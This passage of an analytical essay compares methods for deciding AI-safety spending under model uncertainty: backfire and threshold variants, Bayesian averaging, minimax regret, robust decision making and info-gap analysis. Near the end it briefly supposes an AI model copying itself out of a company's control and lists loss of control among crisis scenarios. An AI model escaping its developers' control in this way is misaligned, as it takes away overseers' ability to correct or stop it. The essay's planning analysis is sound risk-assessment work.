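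Jones's equation does not allow for safety interventions that backfire. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans more powerful systems, and one of them destroys humanity in 2040. The blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives a less dramatic example, in which restricting access to advanced AI may guard against some dangers but make it easier for a few people to concentrate power.

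Suppose that with probability q the spending backfires and raises the risk as fast as it would otherwise have lowered it. The average benefit of each dollar is then multiplied by 1 − 2q, and so is the right side of the equation.

| Probability of backfire (q) | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8% |
| 10% | 13.4% |
| 20% | 10.3% |
| 30% | 5.9% |
| 38% or more | 0 |

The break-even probability of a backfire, at which the preferred choice switches from spending something to spending nothing, is about 38 percent. It is below one half because spending has a cost even when it works. If a backfire did four times as much harm as a success does good, the break-even probability would be about 15 percent.

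A defender of sampling can rightly reply that a 30 percent chance of backfire produces the same equation as lowering φ, the share of the risk that money can remove, from 0.5 to 0.2. Jones had already tried that value of φ and got the same 5.9 percent. Every row of the table down to the break-even point corresponds to some φ between 0 and 0.5, within the range he sampled. Symmetrical backfire is therefore as much a change of input as a change of form. Thinking about form still helped, because an analyst who defines φ as the share money can remove has no obvious reason to lower it for projects that add risk.

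A threshold is different. Suppose spending achieves nothing until it reaches a certain level, and at that level removes all of the removable risk. An international limit on chips might work like this if it fails whenever one large producer stays out. With Jones's inputs, removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.005 × 0.904 × 135, or about 0.61 years of consumption. In his utility function, giving up a share s of income costs s/(1 − s) in the same units. Reaching the threshold is worthwhile as long as that cost is below 0.61, which means up to about 38 percent of GDP. (The match with the break-even probability of backfire is a coincidence.)

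The best policy is then all or nothing. If the threshold is 30 percent of GDP, a government should spend exactly 30 percent, but if it is 40 percent, the government should spend nothing. A government that trusted the original equation and spent 15.8 percent would get no benefit in either case. If the threshold were 5 percent, it would be spending about three times what it needed to. In Jones's function the first dollar always does the most good, so no choice of inputs can reproduce this pattern, and ten million more runs with wider ranges would not have suggested it.

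The answer is just as sensitive after correcting the time units. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers, and the lower of its two medians gives an initial risk of 5 percent. At that risk, the best spending under the corrected equation is 8.3 percent of GDP. A 26 percent chance of backfire reduces that to zero, and a spending threshold is worth reaching only if it is no higher than about 23 percent of GDP.

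### How many forms to try

Backfire and a threshold are two of the unlimited number of forms that the effect of spending could take. Someone who wanted a different answer could assume that spending works well at first and then loses its effect as rivals adapt, or that it works only if it comes early. The possibilities multiply quickly even in a narrow field. Combining the example lists of attackers, targets and methods in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives 560 kinds of cyberattack, before any attack is divided into steps. The modellers reduced that number by looking at past attacks and discarding implausible combinations. AI catastrophes can't be narrowed down in the same way because there is no record of past ones.

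Adding detail to one form of the model is no safer than adding more forms. According to the same methodology, an expert can often judge whether a government's hackers would get into a given network from a general sense of how such attempts turn out. If the modeller instead asks about each route into the network separately, the list will omit some routes that the expert's overall judgement had allowed for. Experts may also picture different attacks as they answer, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen. The suggested rule is to stop dividing a step when the choice of parts would introduce more error than asking about the whole step. This usually happens when there are data on outcomes but not on their mechanisms, so the rule gives less guidance for events with no recorded outcomes.

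A model that looks new can also have the same structure as an old one. Cappelen and colleagues study survival instead of destruction. In their model, humanity survives if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, if governments ban it, if its goals turn out to be harmless, or if people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Destruction requires all four safeguards to fail, so the model multiplies the probabilities of steps that must all go wrong, as in Carlsmith's model but not Soares's. A person who gives each safeguard a 10 percent chance of working gets a 66 percent chance of destruction. That falls to about 6 percent if each safeguard has a 50 percent chance of working, and to one in 10,000 if each has a 90 percent chance. Changing only the inputs can therefore change the answer by a factor of more than 6,500, far more than changing the form did in the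 race model.

An analyst should look for a different model structure before refining the inputs when a plausible alternative could reverse the decision. Structure does not always matter more than inputs. Early questions include whether the intervention can do harm, whether the first dollar spent achieves anything, and whether fixing one problem is enough. A structure that lowers the estimated risk by a third can usually wait. The economist held that no model is better than another for every purpose, and that Carlsmith's chain suits someone who wants only a rough idea of how large the risk is.

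An analyst who follows this advice will often have several defensible forms, each leading to a different recommendation. In the threshold example, the recommendation is 15.8 percent of GDP under one form and either 30 percent or nothing under another. None of the critics offered a rule for weighting the forms.

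## The case for putting probabilities on rival models

Bayesian statisticians weight rival models by giving each one a probability, just as an analyst can set a switch to pick one of two models 80 percent of the time. They update the probabilities when data arrive and choose the action with the best average result, weighted by those probabilities. In their view, a funder who uses only one model has in effect given it a probability of 100 percent.

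The rule averages each action's outcomes across the models, not the actions that are best under each model. The best spending level is 15.8 percent of GDP under Jones's equation (with its original time units) and 30 percent under the variant in which spending below 30 percent achieves nothing. The midpoint, 22.9 percent, is a bad choice because it misses the threshold. If the two models are equally likely, spending 22.9 percent loses about 0.05 years of consumption on average, 15.8 percent roughly breaks even, and 30 percent gains about 0.14 years. Spending 30 percent remains the best choice as long as the threshold variant has a probability above about a quarter.

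### Splitting the variance

Write M₁, M₂ and so on for the candidate models, D for the data and Y for the benefit of an intervention. The model average is

E[Y | D] = Σ P(Mₖ | D) × E[Y | Mₖ, D]

Each weight P(Mₖ | D) is proportional to the model's starting probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the data that in fact turned up. Without data, the weights stay where the analyst first put them. The variance has two parts:

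Var(Y | D) = Σ P(Mₖ | D) × Var(Y | Mₖ, D) + Σ P(Mₖ | D) × (E[Y | Mₖ, D] − E[Y | D])²

The first sum is the average variance within the models, which comes from uncertain inputs. The second is the variance between them, which comes from their disagreement.

Suppose the intervention has a mean benefit of +10 under model 1 and −2 under model 2, with a standard deviation of 2 under each, and that each model has a weight of one half. The overall mean is 4. The variance within each model is 2², or 4. Each model's mean is 6 away from the overall mean, so the variance between models is 36. The total variance is 40, and 90 percent of it comes from uncertainty about which model is right.

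An analyst who sampled only model 1 would report a benefit of about 10 and almost no chance of harm. Perfect knowledge of the inputs would still leave a variance of at least 36 on average, while learning which model was right would leave 4. If the alternative is to do nothing, the value of learning which model is right is 1 unit of benefit, because a funder could then avoid the intervention under model 2 and expect 5 instead of 4.

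Real forecasts can be nearly as lopsided. Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, revisit an oil-price forecast from Draper's *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995). The forecast's total variance was 895, of which only 178, about 20 percent, was within the models. Draper argued that analysts usually report this within-model part. But Dustin and Clarke prove that the same total can be split in many ways, depending on which unknowns the analyst singles out. A figure such as "90 percent structural" therefore depends on how the analyst separated the model's form from its inputs.

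### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A list of rival models doesn't cover the chance that the analysis contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with this by separating the probability of a catastrophe, X, from the probability that the argument about it is sound, A:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A scientific report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose the report puts that probability at one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. One in 1,000 is a low estimate of the chance of a flaw. One estimate for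 biomedical journals put the retraction rate between one in 1,000 and one in 100, assuming all journals were scrutinized as closely as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

The main example is particle colliders. Physicists had calculated that the chance of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider destroying the Earth by turning it into an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw. The argument had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could be alive to observe the opposite. The researchers' corrected limit was below one in a trillion, so the collider still looked safe.

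Doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this, but point out that if the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative estimate is higher. They also apply this doubt to their own reasoning, and find that even if it has a 90 percent chance of being wrong, the one-in-a-billion risk becomes about one in 10 million. A second argument for safety reduces the remaining doubt if it is independent of the first. They praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for giving three arguments, each of which would matter only if the ones before it failed.

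The correction can matter for AI even though, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) puts it, claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw would hardly change an estimate of 10 percent, but few people would put the chance that Carlsmith's six-step chain has the wrong form that low. If that chance is one half, and the risk under some other form is 20 percent, his original estimate of 5 percent becomes 12.5 percent.

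The effect of a single grant is usually tiny. In the simple estimate of 800 lives per million dollars, the intervention had a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose the reasoning behind the grant has a one in 1,000 chance of being backwards, and that if so, the grant adds one percentage point to the risk. The expected increase in risk is then also one in 100,000, which cancels the benefit.

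### Why the top-ranked option disappoints

Picking the top-ranked option adds a further bias, even if each estimate is right on average. An option ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the errors in its estimate are favourable, so whoever picks it should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If three options are all worth zero and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average.

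The optimizer's curse weakens as the options become easier to tell apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. They originally estimated an expected disappointment of 0.22 for options whose true values are 1 unit apart, but later corrected it to 0.54 because of an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards what similar projects achieve. In the simplest version, m is the average value of similar projects, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in this estimate:

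adjusted estimate = m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

Let m and τ both be 100 lives per million dollars. An analyst estimates 300 for project A and 500 for project B, and sampling the inputs gives a σ of 100 for both. The adjusted estimates are 200 and 300, so B looks better. But suppose rival models of B disagree so much that its σ should be 300. Its adjusted estimate is then 140, and A is the better choice. Leaving out the variance between models favours the projects whose models are least certain.

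AI safety has no record of measured results from which to calculate m and τ, so they would also be guesses. The direction of the adjustment is more reliable than its size. An estimate far above those for comparable projects should be discounted more if the form of its model is in doubt.

### What health economists do

Health economists have worked on structural uncertainty for decades, because clinical trials follow patients for a few years while the costs and benefits of a treatment last a lifetime. According to *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models*, they usually show results under several sets of assumptions without formally indicating how plausible each set is.

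In *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009) tried to supply the missing weights for rival models comparing two operations on a swollen aorta. They were unsure about three effects, such as whether the newer operation changed later deaths from heart disease. Including or excluding each effect gave eight models. The chance that the newer operation was worth its cost at £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year (a year in full health, or a longer period in worse health) was 1.1 percent with all three effects included and 52 percent with none.

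The average depended on how the weights were calculated from the data. A criterion that favours models likely to predict well for new patients gave 6.9 percent. A second, which penalises complexity more heavily than the first in large samples, gave 35 percent. Jackson and colleagues prefer the first because deaths among these patients have many causes and no simple model is likely to be true. They also left one question out of the average. Trial data and hospital records gave different death rates after the older operation, and only experts could judge which rate applied to future patients.

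If two standard criteria can differ fivefold on the same trial, data alone do not settle the weights. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, add that researchers almost never observe the lifetime costs and benefits that such models predict, so there is nothing to test a whole model against. They keep one model and add a discrepancy term, δ, for the gap between the model and reality:

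Z = f(X) + δ

δ is the difference between the true benefit, Z, and f(X), the model's result with the correct inputs. Since few people could guess δ directly, the analysts broke a model of exercise on prescription into small steps and asked whether correct inputs to each step would produce a correct output. Where the answer was no, they added an error term, for a total of 48. Each term had a mean of zero and usually a standard deviation of 5 percent of the quantity concerned.

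| Version of the exercise model | Mean net benefit per person | Chance that the programme is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain inputs only | £247 | 77% |
| With 48 discrepancy terms | £247 | 66% |
| After rebuilding the weakest part | £71 | 59% |

The error terms contributed about twice as much to the variance as the inputs did. Most of their effect came from one part of the model, which assumed that people who kept up their exercise would never stop. When Strong and colleagues rebuilt that part so that some people stop each year, the mean benefit fell by 71 percent. Because the error terms had a mean of zero, they could show where the model was weak but not that it overestimated the benefit.

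England's guidance permits both approaches but requires neither. NICE, the body that decides which treatments the National Health Service should pay for, tells companies in its manual to document their structural assumptions, give evidence for them, and separately analyze a representative range of plausible scenarios. In the 2026 text, NICE adds that it "may be possible" to average models or give structural assumptions a probability distribution. Anyone who does so must document the weights, including any expert advice behind them.

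### Missing, duplicated and opposing models

Averaging works best when the true model is among the candidates, which few people would claim about AI risk. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) explains that if the true model is missing, the weights eventually concentrate on the wrong model closest to the truth as data accumulate. Stacking instead chooses the weights that would best have predicted observations held back from the models. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes stacking for sets of models written by a language model, where there is no reason to expect the true model to be included.

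Stacking needs observed outcomes to predict, and there have been no AI catastrophes. A Bayesian can still add "none of these" to the list of models, which serves the same purpose as the second term in Ord and colleagues' formula. Its weight and result would both be guesses, but leaving it out gives it a weight of zero, which is surely wrong.

Equal weights make the result depend on how the analyst counts models, even though they look neutral. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) notes that averaging software typically starts from a prior that favours no model. In the example with benefits of +10 and −2, if someone publishes two more models that differ from model 2 only in detail, the equally weighted mean drops from 4 to 1. With six versions of model 2, the mean is below zero and the funder should do nothing, although nobody has learned anything about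 the intervention.

Modellers borrow from one another, so treating each model as separate can in practice count the same idea twice. For example, an analyst who counted Carlsmith's model and the one by Cappelen and colleagues separately would double-count the form they share. The standard reply is to divide the weight among families of models first and then within each family, although this requires someone to decide what counts as a family. Draper advised choosing candidates that "stake out the corners in the model space", meaning reasonably well-supported models with different predictions.

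An average can also hide a disagreement about whether an intervention helps or harms. The two models behind the mean benefit of 4 predict a large success and a small failure. Together they give only about a 2 percent chance of a result between 2 and 6, the modest success that the average suggests. In the aneurysm study, patients lost 0.023 quality-adjusted years with the newer operation under the main model and gained 0.083 under one alternative. The average was a loss of 0.003, which looks like no effect. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues recommend publishing the separate results alongside the average.

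A Bayesian would reply that the average is meant to guide a choice, not to forecast an outcome. In the example with two models, funding the intervention beats doing nothing whenever model 1 has a probability above one in six, so people who put that probability at 30 and 90 percent can agree to fund it without settling their dispute. Agreement is harder when their probabilities fall on opposite sides of one in six, and a planner may then prefer a rule that uses no probabilities, such as minimax regret. In a climate study that compared the two approaches, minimax regret led to a different policy from averaging.

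## The case for policies that hold up across models

Averaging across models requires a probability for each one, and two funders who give a model probabilities of 5 and 90 percent may have no evidence that could bring them closer. Planners in the RAND tradition set aside the question of which model is likely. They start with a proposed policy, look for conditions in which it would fail, and change it so that it fails in fewer of them. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this running the analysis "backward". The usual order, which they call predict-then-act, starts with a forecast and works out the best response to it. That works well if the forecast is accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise people argue about the forecast instead of the policy, or settle on a plan that suits only one future. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under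 Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that relying on predictions in such conditions can undermine trust.

### Three policies under three models

Suppose a funder can spend one budget on alignment research, on limits to computing power, or on evaluations. In model 1, the danger is a technical problem that research can solve. In model 2, the danger is a race between developers, and research speeds up the race by making AI easier to sell. In model 3, limits on computing power drive developers to countries with laxer rules. The table gives invented benefits in arbitrary units.

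| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 10 | −2 | 3 | 3.67 | 11 |
| Compute limits | 1 | 9 | −1 | 3.00 | 9 |
| Evaluations | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 | 6 |
| Half research, half limits | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.33 | 5.5 |

With equal weights, alignment research comes first. Regret gives a different answer. It measures how much worse a choice does, if a given model is true, than the best available choice under that model:

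regret of policy i under model j = (best result under model j) − (result of policy i under model j)

If model 2 is true, alignment research loses 2 where compute limits would have gained 9, so its regret is 11. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that people who lack probabilities should choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, a rule now called minimax regret. Under this rule, evaluations are the best of the three single policies, although they are not the best under any model. Splitting the budget evenly between research and limits lowers the largest regret further, provided that half the budget produces half the benefit. The best split gives 45 percent to research and 55 percent to limits, for a largest regret of 4.95.

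Probabilities come back at the end, in a different role. Lempert and colleagues would have the analyst ask what someone must believe in order to prefer one option to another. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the probabilities of the three models. Alignment research has a higher average than evaluations when

p₁ + p₃/6 > p₂

A funder who assigns a probability of 30 percent to each of models 1 and 3 gets 35 percent on the left side of the inequality and 40 percent on the right, and so should prefer evaluations to research. Evaluations also beat compute limits on average if model 2 has a probability below 37.5 percent. Both conditions hold for only about 8 percent of the possible ways to divide probability among the three models, so evaluations, the minimax regret choice, are seldom the best option on average.

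It does have one clear advantage over equal weights: adding near-copies of a model leaves the largest regrets where they were.

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied minimax regret to integrated assessment models, which model the climate and the economy together. They assembled 100 such models from published components, found the best path for cutting emissions under each, and tested every path under every model. Within each model they averaged over the uncertain inputs, and they used regret only for uncertainty about the model's structure. The path with the smallest worst-case regret reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. Weighting the 100 models equally and maximising average welfare delays that date by nearly thirty years.

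Aversion to regret may not explain the whole gap. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the path with the lowest average regret, and it too reached zero in 2050. But when models are weighted equally, the option on a list with the lowest average regret is always the one with the highest average result, because the best result under each model is a fixed number. In the table above, alignment research has both. The two rules can lead to different options only if the lists or the units differ. The lists differed here because Rennels and colleagues applied the regret rules to 100 ready-made paths but could construct a new path for the averaging rule.

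### Robust Decision Making, step by step

Lempert demonstrates Robust Decision Making (RDM) with an early study of whether governments should rely on a carbon tax alone or also subsidize low-emission technology.

Analysts and the parties to the decision first frame it by listing the uncertainties that none of them controls, the policies they could adopt, the relationships that connect actions to results, and the measures of success. The carbon study had 30 uncertain inputs and four policies: a tax, a subsidy, both, or neither. It connected policies to results with a simulated economy in which producers learn about new technologies from one another. The main measure was regret in the value of world economic output.

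Next, a computer runs each policy in a large number of futures. The carbon study used 1,611. A search algorithm had picked them to differ from one another as much as possible while still reproducing the economic history of 1950 to 2000. Emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures. Unlike Monte Carlo draws, RDM runs are chosen only to cover the possibilities, so how often a result appears among them is not an estimate of its probability.

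The third step, scenario discovery, looks for a short description of the futures in which a policy fails. The description usually takes the form of a "box", a set of limits on a few inputs. Two measures show how good a box is:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box

Suppose a limit on computing power fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and many of the failures combine two conditions: the number of chips needed halves every year because of better algorithms, and a major chip producer stays out of the agreement. If 150 runs meet both conditions and the limit fails in 120 of them, coverage is 60 percent (120 of 200 failures) and density is 80 percent (120 of 150 runs). Dropping one condition would capture more of the failures, but also more runs in which the limit works.

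The usual algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box around all the runs and repeatedly peels a thin slice off one side, so that failures make up a growing share of what is left. In a worked example, EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* applies it to 882 runs containing 89 cases of interest. The first box holds 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100 percent and its coverage is 51 percent (45 of the 89). But describing the box takes limits on six inputs, which is a lot for a committee to keep in mind. Analysts can instead use decision trees, which often score better on both measures but tend to need too many separate regions to be useful to policymakers, according to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025).

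The carbon study predates these algorithms, so the analysts picked the five inputs most strongly correlated with emissions and compared the policies across them. The tax alone did only slightly better where new technology spreads easily or climate damage is low, and the combination did better elsewhere.

Helgeson explains that this step also spares experts from forecasting every feature of the future, because they only have to judge the probability of the condition in which the policy fails. However, the box does not distinguish narrow failures from disasters. Analysts also fit it to the policy they started from, so it may suit another policy badly.

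In the last step, the parties revise the policy to address the weakness, weigh the revision's drawbacks against the failures it prevents, and run the test again. They may repeat the cycle several times. At the end of the carbon study, the analysts used a search algorithm to look for futures that would overturn their conclusion, varying inputs they had not examined. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing up the study and found no plausible counterexample.

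However, all 1,611 futures came from the same simulated economy with different inputs, so the study stress-tested its policies mostly against parameter uncertainty. RDM can also handle models with different structures, as Rennels and colleagues did using regret, but researchers have to build those models first. This is not the usual practice even in climate policy. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) finds that modellers in that field mainly vary parameters and rarely use the results to design robust policies.

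### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate and a target. It asks how wrong the estimate could be before a policy misses the target:

robustness of a policy = the largest α for which its worst result within a distance α of the best estimate still meets the target

The analyst prefers the policy that meets the funder's target at the largest α. In the invented example, suppose the best estimate is that model 1 is certainly right, and let α be the probability that may belong to the other two models instead. Alignment research does worst if all of α belongs to model 2, with an average benefit of 10 − 12α. Evaluations do worst if it all belongs to model 3, with an average benefit of 4 − 2α. If the funder needs a benefit of at least 3, research meets the target for α up to 58 percent, and evaluations only up to 50 percent. If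 the funder needs 2, research meets the target up to 67 percent, and evaluations meet it at any α. The preference switches from evaluations to research when the target rises above 2.8.

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician, has long argued that info-gap is a new name for an old worst-case rule, Abraham Wald's maximin, which picks the option whose worst result is best. Ben-Haim replies that a worst-case rule requires the user to know how bad things could get, whereas info-gap requires only a target. The example supports much of what both men say. Comparing 10 − 12α with 4 − 2α at any given α compares worst cases, so the mathematics is Wald's. But the funder never had to choose an α, and different targets led to different policies.

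A bigger problem is that the result depends on which model the analysis starts from. If the best estimate is model 2, a target of 3 favours compute limits, which meet it up to an α of 60 percent, while alignment research misses it even at an α of zero. McPhail, Maier and colleagues conclude in *Robustness Metrics* that info-gap is unsuited to deep uncertainty because it measures robustness only near an expected future. They also object that it lets every uncertain factor vary at the same rate. An analyst could repeat the exercise from several starting points, but would then need a way to combine the answers, and the funders in this example disagree about how to do that.

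### Plans that change course

A policy can also be robust because it changes. An adaptive plan sets out the first steps, the trends to watch, and the observations that will trigger a change of course. RAND's planners develop such plans by listing the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were false, then picking a "signpost" for each, an observable sign that the assumption is starting to fail. Lempert and colleagues describe a test for a Californian water agency in which a check every five years was enough to cut the number of high-cost futures from about 120 to about 30 out of 200.

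Suppose the funder spends half the budget on evaluations now, waits until a signpost shows which model is right, and then spends the other half on whatever is best under that model. The benefits are 7, 6.5 and 2.5 under the three models, and the largest regret is 3, compared with 4.95 for the best fixed split. This assumes that money spent later does as much good as money spent now.

It also assumes that the signpost is right. If it points to model 1 when model 2 is true, the second half goes to alignment research, the total benefit is 1 and the regret is 8. That is worse than a fixed split or spending everything on evaluations. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the same difficulty with real triggers for AI, where false alarms erode the triggers' credibility and create pressure to relax them, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

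### A policy that nobody chooses

The standard objection to minimax regret is that the policy it selects depends on options that nobody takes. For example, the table could include a fourth policy, a campaign for a moratorium on large training runs, with benefits of −5, 14 and −5.

| | Largest regret among three policies | Largest regret with the moratorium added |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 11 | 16 |
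| Compute limits | 9 | 9 |
| Evaluations | 6 | 10 |
| Moratorium | – | 15 |

Adding the moratorium changes the minimax regret choice from evaluations to compute limits, even though the moratorium itself is not chosen. The moratorium raises the best possible result under model 2 from 9 to 14, which adds 5 to every other policy's regret there. This increases the largest regret for evaluations but not for compute limits, whose largest regret is under model 1.

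Evaluations and compute limits haven't changed, and their averages are still 3.33 and 3.00. A lobbyist for compute limits who understood the rule could win the argument by introducing an extreme proposal that everyone would vote down. Splitting the budget doesn't remove the problem. The best split between research and limits was 45/55 without the moratorium and is 20/80 with it.

Defenders of regret can reply that the moratorium is relevant even though nobody chooses it, because it shows that far more is at stake under model 2 than the original table suggested. A funder who cares about missed opportunities should take one that large into account.

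The weakness of this reply is that the moratorium was possible even before anyone listed it. If it matters, it already mattered then, so the rule is reliable only when the list includes every feasible policy.

People who use robust decision making rarely choose a policy by minimax regret alone. More often, they count the futures in which a policy does acceptably well. If the funder needs a benefit of at least 2, evaluations pass under all three models, whatever other policies are being compared. But the choice of threshold is also a judgement. If the funder needs at least 5, evaluations pass under none of the models, while research and limits pass under one each.

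Bayesians also object that a choice can imply probabilities even when the chooser refuses to state them. A funder who thinks model 1 is 60 percent likely and the others 20 percent each expects a benefit of 6.2 from alignment research and 3.6 from evaluations. Choosing evaluations for robustness lowers that funder's expected benefit by 2.6. The planners answer that their methods are meant for groups that don't share probabilities, where no one person's average has authority over the others. That is a fair answer for a government or a committee, but less so for a donor acting alone.

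### Which measure, and which futures

Even with a fixed list of policies, different measures of robustness can produce different rankings. Evaluations rank above the even split under Wald's maximin because their worst result is 2, compared with 1 for the split. The split ranks higher under minimax regret. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes maximin as often too conservative because it depends only on the worst case.

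McPhail and colleagues compared 11 measures of robustness by checking how often two of them ranked a pair of options in the same order. Maximin and minimax regret agreed on 98 percent of pairs for flood control at Lake Como in Italy, but on only 46 percent for the water supply of southern Adelaide, slightly below the 50 percent expected by chance. Measures differ in whether they use absolute results or regret, which futures they count, and how they combine results across those futures. These differences don't matter when one option does better than another in every future, but decisions that easy seldom need this kind of analysis.

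They advise fitting the measure to the decision. A city that must not run out of water should count the futures in which supply meets demand, while one that worries about building too much should look at regret. *How robust is a robust policy?* tried five measures on a European energy policy and recommends using several at once. Doing so at least shows a decision maker when the result depends on the choice of measure.

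The choice of futures is harder to defend. Suppose the original table had a fourth model, in which published test results set off a race, so that evaluations lose 10 while research gains 3 and limits gain 2. The largest regret for evaluations would rise to 13, the highest of the three, and compute limits would win. Anyone allowed to add a future can therefore veto a policy. To prevent this, the planners have to exclude some futures as too implausible, which is a judgement of probability, even if only a rough one.

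The selection can also be unintentionally lopsided. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat.

Planners reply that people who can't agree whether a future has a 3 or a 7 percent chance can often agree that policies should be tested against it. They also invite each party to contribute the futures it fears, and publish the list. Judging a policy by how many futures it does well in, rather than by its worst one, keeps a single odd case among thousands from ruling it out. But this method has the same problem as equal weights, because a cluster of near-copies counts many times over.

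These objections apply to decision rules, but much of RDM doesn't involve applying one. Helgeson observes that applied methods for deep uncertainty often have no discernible decision rule and mainly help people work out which options and contingencies to consider. For example, learning that a compute limit fails when algorithms improve quickly and one producer doesn't take part is useful even to a funder who then assigns probabilities as a Bayesian would.

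### Applying the methods to AI

In 2023, in the online series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, Max Reddel proposed using these methods for AI governance, partly to get people to start working on it. His plan was to simulate developers, governments and the public as separate agents, each with its own aims and rules of behaviour. A search algorithm would look for combinations of policies where no alternative does better on one measure, such as safety, without doing worse on another, such as economic growth. The analyst would then test these combinations in tens of thousands of futures.

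Reddel described his sketches of such models as very rough. The relationships are the hardest part to specify, because the simulation would need an equation for how developers respond to a new rule, and there is little evidence on that. He warned against borrowing standard economic models, which tend to assume markets in equilibrium and people with perfect foresight. His agent-based models avoid those assumptions but need others, so doubt about the model's form would remain unless someone built several versions.

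Parts of the approach were already in use. Mengesha points out that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain triggers that require the company to add safeguards or hold a model back when it reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. These triggers rely on one company's own tests and treat each hazard separately. They do not cover, for example, a model that copies itself out of the company's control but fails to improve itself further. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their planned responses to a common set of scenarios, so that an authority could spot gaps and conflicts before a crisis. Companies have reason to resist because a filed plan limits their freedom to act when competition is fierce.

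The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, from August 2026, goes further towards an application, although they write that capability-based planning "has yet to be applied seriously to AI". They ask what a government should be able to do in an AI crisis, whatever form it takes. Their four classes of scenario are loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. To avoid a biased selection, they looked for scenarios covering all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then rated government capabilities against each scenario and ranked the capabilities under several decision rules, without giving any scenario a probability.

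Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most of the rules. If that result holds, a government could start on them before deciding how cautious it wants to be. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed system qualified in 32 percent. The other rules agree partly because they apply different cut-offs to the same ratings of effectiveness and side effects.

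In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities rated had no substitute, so a gap in any one of those 12 would make the response fail. A government that built half of them might gain very little, much as spending below a threshold achieves nothing.

The evidence for these results is thin. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, did the rating itself, and gave each capability at most two ratings. The team treats the specific ranking as tentative. The pilot also has no simulation model, so it relies on the raters to foresee how a capability might fail and cannot search thousands of runs for combinations of conditions they hadn't considered.

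## The case against giving a single figure

Planners in the RAND tradition avoid a single figure because the parties to a decision disagree about it. Other critics would object even if the parties agreed. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has the evidence to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe well enough for a government to act on the result. The philosopher Hilary Greaves and the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni question whether anyone, even with better forecasts, can weigh up all the consequences of trying to prevent a catastrophe.

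### Forecasts that nobody can check

A government that relies on a forecast to restrict what people may do owes them an explanation, especially those the restriction harms, such as companies that build on freely downloadable AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's track record.

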